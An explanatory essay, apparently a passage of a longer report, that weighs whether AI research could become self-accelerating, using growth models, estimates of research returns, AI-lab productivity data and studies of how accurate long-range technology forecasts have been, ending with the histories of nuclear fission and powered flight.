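Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent, but the man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers's reply to Searle implies that a system could improve its successor without understanding anything. But no test result can refute Searle's conclusion, because he allowed that the answers might be perfect.

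Penrose's objection matters more here because it is about what computers can do. He started from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He thought that mathematicians can see that such statements are true and must therefore be doing something no computer can. If AI research needs that kind of insight, ordinary computers will never do all of it.

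Recent results make this less plausible without ruling it out. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, the kind people often attribute to insight or taste. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and that a newer one, Mythos Preview, beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. But this is a company's own test of separate decisions, and a system could do well on it without ever having an idea as important as the transformer. Penrose's supporters can still argue that computers can't have such ideas.

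### When does each improvement speed up the next?

Suppose that computers can do the research, that AI does all of it, and that the number of chips stays fixed. "Software efficiency" is the amount of useful AI work a company gets out of each chip. A simple model then works as follows:

1. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month.
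2. Improvements get harder to find. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency doubles r times.
3. So each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
4. Twice as many researchers share that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, even if AI is doing all the research. If r is 1.4, the next doubling needs 1.64 times as much work, so twice as many researchers take 0.82 times as long to achieve it. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much work, and twice as many researchers take 1.35 times as long.

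Small differences in r add up quickly. In this table the first doubling takes six months, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 27 years |
| 1 | just as long | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | about 3 years |
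| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | about 2 years 5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | about 1 year 3 months |

When r is above 1, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about 33 months at r = 1.4). Real software has limits, since no program will make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore let r fall to zero as software approaches its limit. They guess that this limit is between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first system to automate AI research. The human brain gives them some reason to think there is room for improvement, because they estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation they assume for training such a system.

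The simple formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, which gives 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Under their middle assumptions, p is about 0.3, so each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last at r = 1.4 and 1.09 times as long at r = 0.7. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1, but both effects are much weaker than in the simple formula.

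### What the model leaves out

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to run experiments. Davidson and Houlden imagine a system that replaces every human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software to improve only about eight times as fast, with a range of two to 32.

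Nobody knows how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this from company data, but their results were inconclusive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the fixed supply of computing power and the months it takes to train each new model as the two main obstacles to runaway progress. It argues that researchers could get around both, because more efficient software also lets experiments and training runs use less computing power and finish sooner. But some of these efficiency gains may depend on growing scale, and might stop if companies stopped adding chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training methods improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models and by only 1.5 times for small ones.

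Good training data could also run short. Beren Millidge, a researcher quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, thinks that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering out bad data probably gives only a one-time gain. AI systems might be able to keep producing new exercises to train their successors, but researchers are only beginning to learn how to design such exercises well.

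People may continue to do some tasks, which would limit the overall speedup. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of model development than at others, and think this is likely to produce "growth spurts" that stall at the parts AI can't improve. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can only double.

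The model also leaves out the extra money that better AI earns, which buys more chips and data. Progress can therefore continue for years even when r is below 1, as it has so far, and could still lead to fully automated research. That route depends on money, electricity and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects.

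### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are in the shallows and easy to catch, but each one after that takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

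His main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and his co-authors found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more people and money.

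This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Chip researchers therefore got roughly five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Bloom asked whether a fixed number of researchers could keep up the pace, and they couldn't. But in a self-improvement loop, the number of researchers grows with every success. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the more general point that progress can accelerate even while each further improvement takes more work.

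We can't infer r for AI software from the chip figure, because software may run out of easy improvements much sooner. The figure also doesn't show that chips could drive a fast feedback loop, since a better chip design adds no researchers until a factory has made the chips.

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only that it would then quickly go far beyond it. He calls that an extraordinary claim and puts the burden of proof on those who make it. Like Modis, he points out that fast growth often stops. World population, for example, had been growing faster and faster, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

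He also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. Chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of protein structure have improved linearly while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. At least for games, this depends on the scale used. In the usual chess rating system, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. It isn't clear which scale better represents research ability.

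Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is harder to answer. The thesis is Chalmers's assumption that design ability rises in step with intelligence, and he supports it by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in ability, he argues, allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer.

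In Bostrom's version of the argument, the rate at which AI improves equals the design effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, which he calls recalcitrance. If the effort is high and recalcitrance stays low, intelligence explodes. He expects low recalcitrance partly because an AI trained on a small database could improve by training on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that this would help, but sees no reason to think such gains would be large and lasting enough to lead to superintelligence.

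### Estimates of r for AI software

Everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about how fast. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, presents methods for estimating the rate. Davidson and Houlden consider Epoch's analysis of computer vision the best data available. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times.

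Davidson and Houlden then adjust that figure to fit the case they care about, in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips:

| Adjustment | r becomes |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable, which counts double | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
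| Researchers no longer get bigger machines, with new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder still by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and several steps are close to guesses. For the first adjustment, small experiments suggested a multiplier of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They gave more weight to the experiments and chose 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final figure would have been about 1.0, which is the dividing line.

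They express their uncertainty as a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, the doublings in the table above would take nine thousand years at 0.4 and fifteen months at 3.6. They also put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. That figure follows from the range, since 58% of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use, so it is no more reliable than their guesses about the two ends.

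The estimates give reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction. Forethought concluded in an earlier report that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Anyone who is sure that self-improvement would stall has to explain why r is well below 1 when the best available data give 1.4 before downward adjustments. Those adjustments all rest on real obstacles, so anyone who is sure of an explosion has to explain why they are too large.

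### What AI had contributed by late 2026

AI already assists with research, though most of the measurements come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's engineers went from using chatbots that produced short snippets of code to using agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean making eight times as much progress.

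OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI reached its goal "according to its own metrics". The 3.1 figure includes time agents spend on dead ends, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that it measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many people they could replace.

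The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up. If that is right, AI assistance is already speeding up progress as well as changing programmers' daily work.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it says people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, an anonymous educational website, quotes Anthropic's research institute as writing, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

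Tests of AI agents working alone also show a gap. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times as fast, in 82 steps, and METR started the AI models from an advanced stage of that work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models made only small contributions. This was a hard place to start, as METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Cunningham and colleagues report that on other optimisation problems, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours, but that models do badly at complicated debugging.

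*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot fills baskets quickly at first, but people have to pick the rest. Better models can reach higher, so full automation depends on whether new models eventually reach all the fruit.

Even if machines could do every task, companies might keep people involved. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

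AI progress may not become self-accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it would keep accelerating if AI companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, those 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to happen as quickly as the last. They therefore set the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15% per point.

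Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that its AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure even lower. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

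The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on a 2024 study's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of ten times a year. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calculation very loose and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

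METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't show whether the pace of progress will keep rising, because a single jump in speed has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have gained once from adopting coding agents, in which case the new pace will hold or slow. Or each model may be speeding up work on the next by more than the model before it did, in which case the pace will keep rising. It will take several more generations of models to tell which is right, and the companies are adding chips the whole time, which speeds up progress in either case.

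## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Anyone who expects self-improving AI to arrive "sooner or later" is relying on a long-range forecast, meaning one about events ten or more years ahead. Individual hits and misses, such as Modis's low ceiling for internet use, are weak evidence of how reliable such forecasts are, because people remember the ones that fit their opinion of forecasters. A fairer test is to collect everything a group of forecasters predicted and count how much of it came true.

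In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such counts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found a few but concluded that they were hard to learn much from.

### Why past forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser gave seven reasons, starting with vague wording. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a program that only did well on IQ tests. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to check against the true figure of about 6.1 billion.

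Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of the sources counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely state how confident they are, so nobody can check their calibration. Few exercises include a baseline showing how well a simpler method, such as polling educated people at the time or drawing a straight line through past data, would have done on the same questions. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a good score reflects skill or easy questions. A forecaster can score 100% by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

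Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known exercises usually had no plan for checking the results. Some exercises that did plan a check used a scoring method that rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The average penalty is 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty is the square of the gap, the averages are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest answer is best. A scoring method that always favours the honest answer is called a proper scoring rule.

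Very few studies were controlled experiments, so when one group of forecasters did better than another, nobody could be sure why. The more accurate group might have used a better method, known more about the subject or had easier questions.

Muehlhauser's last reason was that past forecasts may not resemble the ones people want to make now. Open Philanthropy's staff often forecast the results of grants quickly, in loose terms, and without past cases to go by. Forecasts of self-improving AI have a similar problem, since there are no earlier intelligence explosions to learn from.

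### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel score the list and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were both good and on time.

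*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with scientific backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

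About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their main list. They described the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which corresponds to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each item on the main list more than an 83% chance. On that reading, they should have expected at least 83 successes, but they got about 45. The inference isn't certain, because they also wrote that their book wasn't an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to avoid given the numbers they chose.

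Earlier forecasters did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help.

### Military technology

Military planners have to look further ahead than most companies, because a major weapon can take 20 years to develop. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. Its five sources include a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements from these sources, including "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

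Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, so each forecast had four to ten judges. A forecast counted as entirely true if somebody in the developed world had built the system and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or started using it, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the prevailing view and the most knowledgeable judges.

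The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the statements were at least half true, and their figures imply that 73% were more than half true. Their highest figure, 89%, is the share that pointed to a promising direction for research, whether or not anyone had built the technology.

As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did best. The 38 statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This gives some reason to trust long-range forecasts of the cost and speed of computing, but less reason to trust forecasts of when computers will be able to do a kind of work they have never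 done before.

The 0.76 figure has several limitations. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and the forecasters might have done worse on a complete list. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned some cautious remarks into firm predictions. The list also contains opposing forecasts. One source expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another expected none on aircraft or ground vehicles. If no such guns appeared, the pair added one success to the total without showing that forecasters as a group knew what was coming.

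The judges also finished in 2018, so a few forecasts that they marked as wrong could still have come true by 2020. Kott and Perconti think it is a much more serious limitation that they didn't count the important technologies that nobody forecast. A group could get every prediction right and still miss the invention that decided the next war. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a short paper for NATO, nevertheless recommends long-term forecasts as a guide to military research.

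### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

In 2013, Fye and three colleagues reported much lower accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti, the study found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded when made up to ten years ahead, but only 14% when made eleven or more years ahead.

Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring rule. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. If a forecast made in 2000 predicted a technology for 2020, the margin would be six years, so the technology would have to arrive between 2014 and 2026. If it arrived in 2010, the forecast would fail under Fye's rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's, which required only that the technology exist by the deadline.

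The samples also differ. Fye's team excluded forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead as outliers, while Kott and Perconti studied almost only such forecasts. Together, the two results therefore don't show that accuracy falls to 14% after a decade and then recovers.

Fye's team tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate overall. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, though often not at the predicted time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

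Muehlhauser paid for a follow-up study that focused on long-range forecasts, but he found its results hard to interpret and advises against drawing major conclusions from them. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. Under that rule, a 1970 forecast that a device would be common by 2000 would be wrong if the device became common in 1980.

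Two smaller studies that Kott and Perconti cite reported better results, though neither is strong evidence. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine wouldn't. It was right about 13 of them (72%). Tossing a coin for each would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. TechCast, a forecasting project, predicts when 30% of potential users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. By TechCast's own checks, its forecasts made ten years ahead were off by an average of one to three years.

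### Were the futurists fine or terrible?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, wanted to test people who hadn't become famous for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he remembered that people called them the "Big Three". At his request, the consultancy Arb Research searched 475 files containing about a third of their non-fiction, and hired contractors to help score hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

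| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out unclear cases | Share right, counting unclear cases as wrong | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 right, 11 wrong |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 right, 10 wrong |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 right, 16 wrong |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents and look at photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

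In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) gives Arb's verdict that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Karnofsky is a little more generous: he was impressed by Asimov, thought Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and considered their record good enough to show that long-range prediction isn't hopeless. He argues that these were casual guesses by novelists, so people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast should do at least as well. He was interested in their record because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead.

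Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for what counts as "fine". Arb tried to make up for this by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). But the raters already knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true can seem more obvious than it did at the time.

A software engineer who scored futurists on his blog reached a much harsher verdict. Starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, he gave Ray Kurzweil credit for only 4 of 59 predictions (7%), though Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had written too vaguely for him to score.

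These scores don't directly contradict Arb's because they cover different people. Kurzweil is the only futurist both Karnofsky and the engineer discuss. Karnofsky describes two earlier assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record between "mediocre" and "fine". The engineer objected that the 2019 totals combined votes from volunteers who had each rated different predictions. When he used the average rating for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as plainly true and 32 as plainly false.

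Different rules for scoring unclear predictions explain much of the remaining disagreement. Arb sometimes scored a statement that something "may well" happen as correct. The engineer refused to score such statements because they can't be wrong. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, while the engineer counted them as misses.

The choice of scoring rules can greatly change a futurist's measured accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, 20 came true exactly as written, 15 were near misses, 25 said that something "may" happen and it did, and 40 were wrong. Counting the "may" predictions as successes and excluding the near misses gives a score of 45 out of 85, or 53%. Excluding the "may" predictions and counting the near misses as failures gives 20 out of 75, or 27%.

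Easy predictions can distort a score even when everyone agrees about what happened. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. That takes good judgment, but a forecaster who always bets on continuity will fail to predict a revolution. Some of Kurzweil's few successes were also unexciting, such as his prediction that ear implants would be in wide use in 2019. Among the three novelists, Heinlein's score falls from 32% to 6% when only difficult predictions are counted, while Clarke's rises from 47% to 58%.

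The stricter rule is better for deciding whether to bet on a prediction as written, but the looser one may be better for judging whether a writer noticed the right developments, which is closer to what Karnofsky wanted to know. Under either rule, a reader who expected Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to come true by that year would have been wrong most of the time.

The engineer also found people with better records, including a programmer who got about half of his predictions right, mostly for the following five to ten years. The engineer credits their deep knowledge of their own fields. This conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise made little difference. Wise has the better sample, because the engineer chose his successful forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right.

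### What Tetlock's experts could foresee

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself. Beginning in the 1980s, he asked 284 experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events, such as whether a country's ruling party would lose its majority two elections later. The possible answers covered every outcome and didn't overlap, so he could compare the experts with random guessing (he called it a "dart-throwing chimp"), which is right a third of the time on a question with three answers.

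Most of the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's research looked only three to five years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. Even so, people often cite his work as proof that nobody can see more than a few years ahead. He wrote with Dan Gardner in 2015 that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser points out that the decline was smaller than he had expected from hearing this claim.

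Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, had even shorter horizons, mostly of one to six months. Open Philanthropy published a chart from one of the project's reports that shows accuracy at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely side. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This fits the idea that skilled forecasters' accuracy falls slowly as the horizon lengthens, but the chart covers only about a year, so it can't show how accurate they are twenty years ahead.

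In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored some long-range forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose forecasts about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie, both of which rarely change. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for the border forecasts.

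These questions were about politics rather than engineering, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI can improve itself. They are more relevant to whether governments will stop it. The result for nuclear weapons suggests that experts can partly predict which countries will hold back from a dangerous technology, even decades ahead. But most countries neither build a bomb nor give one up in any given decade, which makes their behavior easier to predict, and experts had many past decisions to study. They would have no such history for predicting a worldwide ban on an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

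### Possible, on time, and wanted

Most of these studies give a single score for three different skills: predicting what will be possible, when it will be possible, and whether people will adopt it.

Forecasters seem to be best at predicting what technology will be able to do. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system existed. They ignored how widely armies used it, because that depends on wars and budgets as well as technology. Their forecasters did far better than Fye's, who had to get the date roughly right. Arb's figures show a similar pattern. The three novelists were right about 51% of the time when they predicted only what technology would be able to do (110 right and 106 wrong), but about 35% of the time when they predicted how it would interact with the economy or culture (61 right and 112 wrong). Clarke made most of the predictions in both groups, but Asimov and Heinlein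 were also more accurate in the first group.

Timing is harder to assess from these studies. Albright's judges could rate a forecast "Not Yet" if it might still come true, but those forecasts counted as failures along with the absurd ones. His 45% is therefore a poor guide to how many of Kahn and Wiener's innovations will ever exist. Most of the novelists' predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each one its author's average horizon, a deadline the author had not chosen for it.

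What people will do with a technology may be the hardest thing to forecast. Wise found that Americans were significantly worse at predicting the effects of new technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves. For example, Kahn and Wiener expected automated grocery and department stores by 2000, which engineers could have built but few shoppers wanted.

Heinlein's remarks about space travel show how hard it can be to tell the skills apart. In 1949 he wrote that it was "waiting at your front door" and that "It's yours when you pay for it". Arb's scorer read this as a prediction of commercial travel between planets, which would make it wrong. A reader of Arb's report thought Heinlein was right, taking him to mean that the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it.

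Claims about self-improving AI can be just as ambiguous. Bostrom's completion conjecture depends mostly on predicting which capabilities people will eventually obtain. Forecasters have been best at this kind of prediction, but the scored forecasts looked decades ahead, whereas the conjecture has no deadline. Vinge's 2030 forecast also has to get the timing right. The popular claim that only a catastrophe could prevent self-improvement needs no date, but it does require knowing that people will choose to build the technology and then use it. Wise's forecasters and Arb's novelists were most often wrong about this kind of choice.

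## What do fission, flight and fusion show about foresight?

People who expect self-improving AI often point to atomic energy and powered flight, which well-known experts dismissed shortly before they arrived. Doubters point to fusion power, which optimists since the 1950s have said is about twenty years away. The popular versions of these stories leave out details that change what they show.

### Nuclear fission

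On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester about efforts to turn one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's account of the meeting, reports his warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he was referring to the means and knowledge available at the time. Newspapers tended to drop that qualification. Two days after the meeting, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried the words "A THEORY EXPLODED".

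Rutherford's qualified claim was right. Physicists split nuclei by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He also seems to have been pessimistic about the long run, since a biography quotes his belief that people were "not likely ever" to get commercially valuable power from atoms.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If an element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would split a kilogram of uranium. The idea was less sudden than legend has it. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces it to an exchange of ideas between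 disciplines, and the year before, Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs.

Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise the £2,000. On 21 December 1938, after experiments on indium had failed too, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later a German journal published Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's evidence that neutrons split uranium, the discovery that made his idea workable.

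Early in 1939 Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Enrico Fermi that uranium might make a chain reaction and bombs possible. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him to explain, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it.

Writers on AI risk like this story, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it. But a single estimate of 10% is weak evidence that Fermi was a bad forecaster. He had thought of the chain reaction independently, and he soon set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn detected them on 3 March 1939. Fermi later led the team that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942 (Lanouette, *Ideas by Szilard, physics by Fermi*),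 nine years after Rutherford's speech and less than four years after Fermi's estimate.

### Powered flight

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated. By Wilbur's own account, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page on the history of the invention, he then told his brother that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces, he remembered saying fifty years, which for a man of 34 meant much the same thing. Popular accounts have him saying a thousand years, a figure that came from Orville's memory. The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903.

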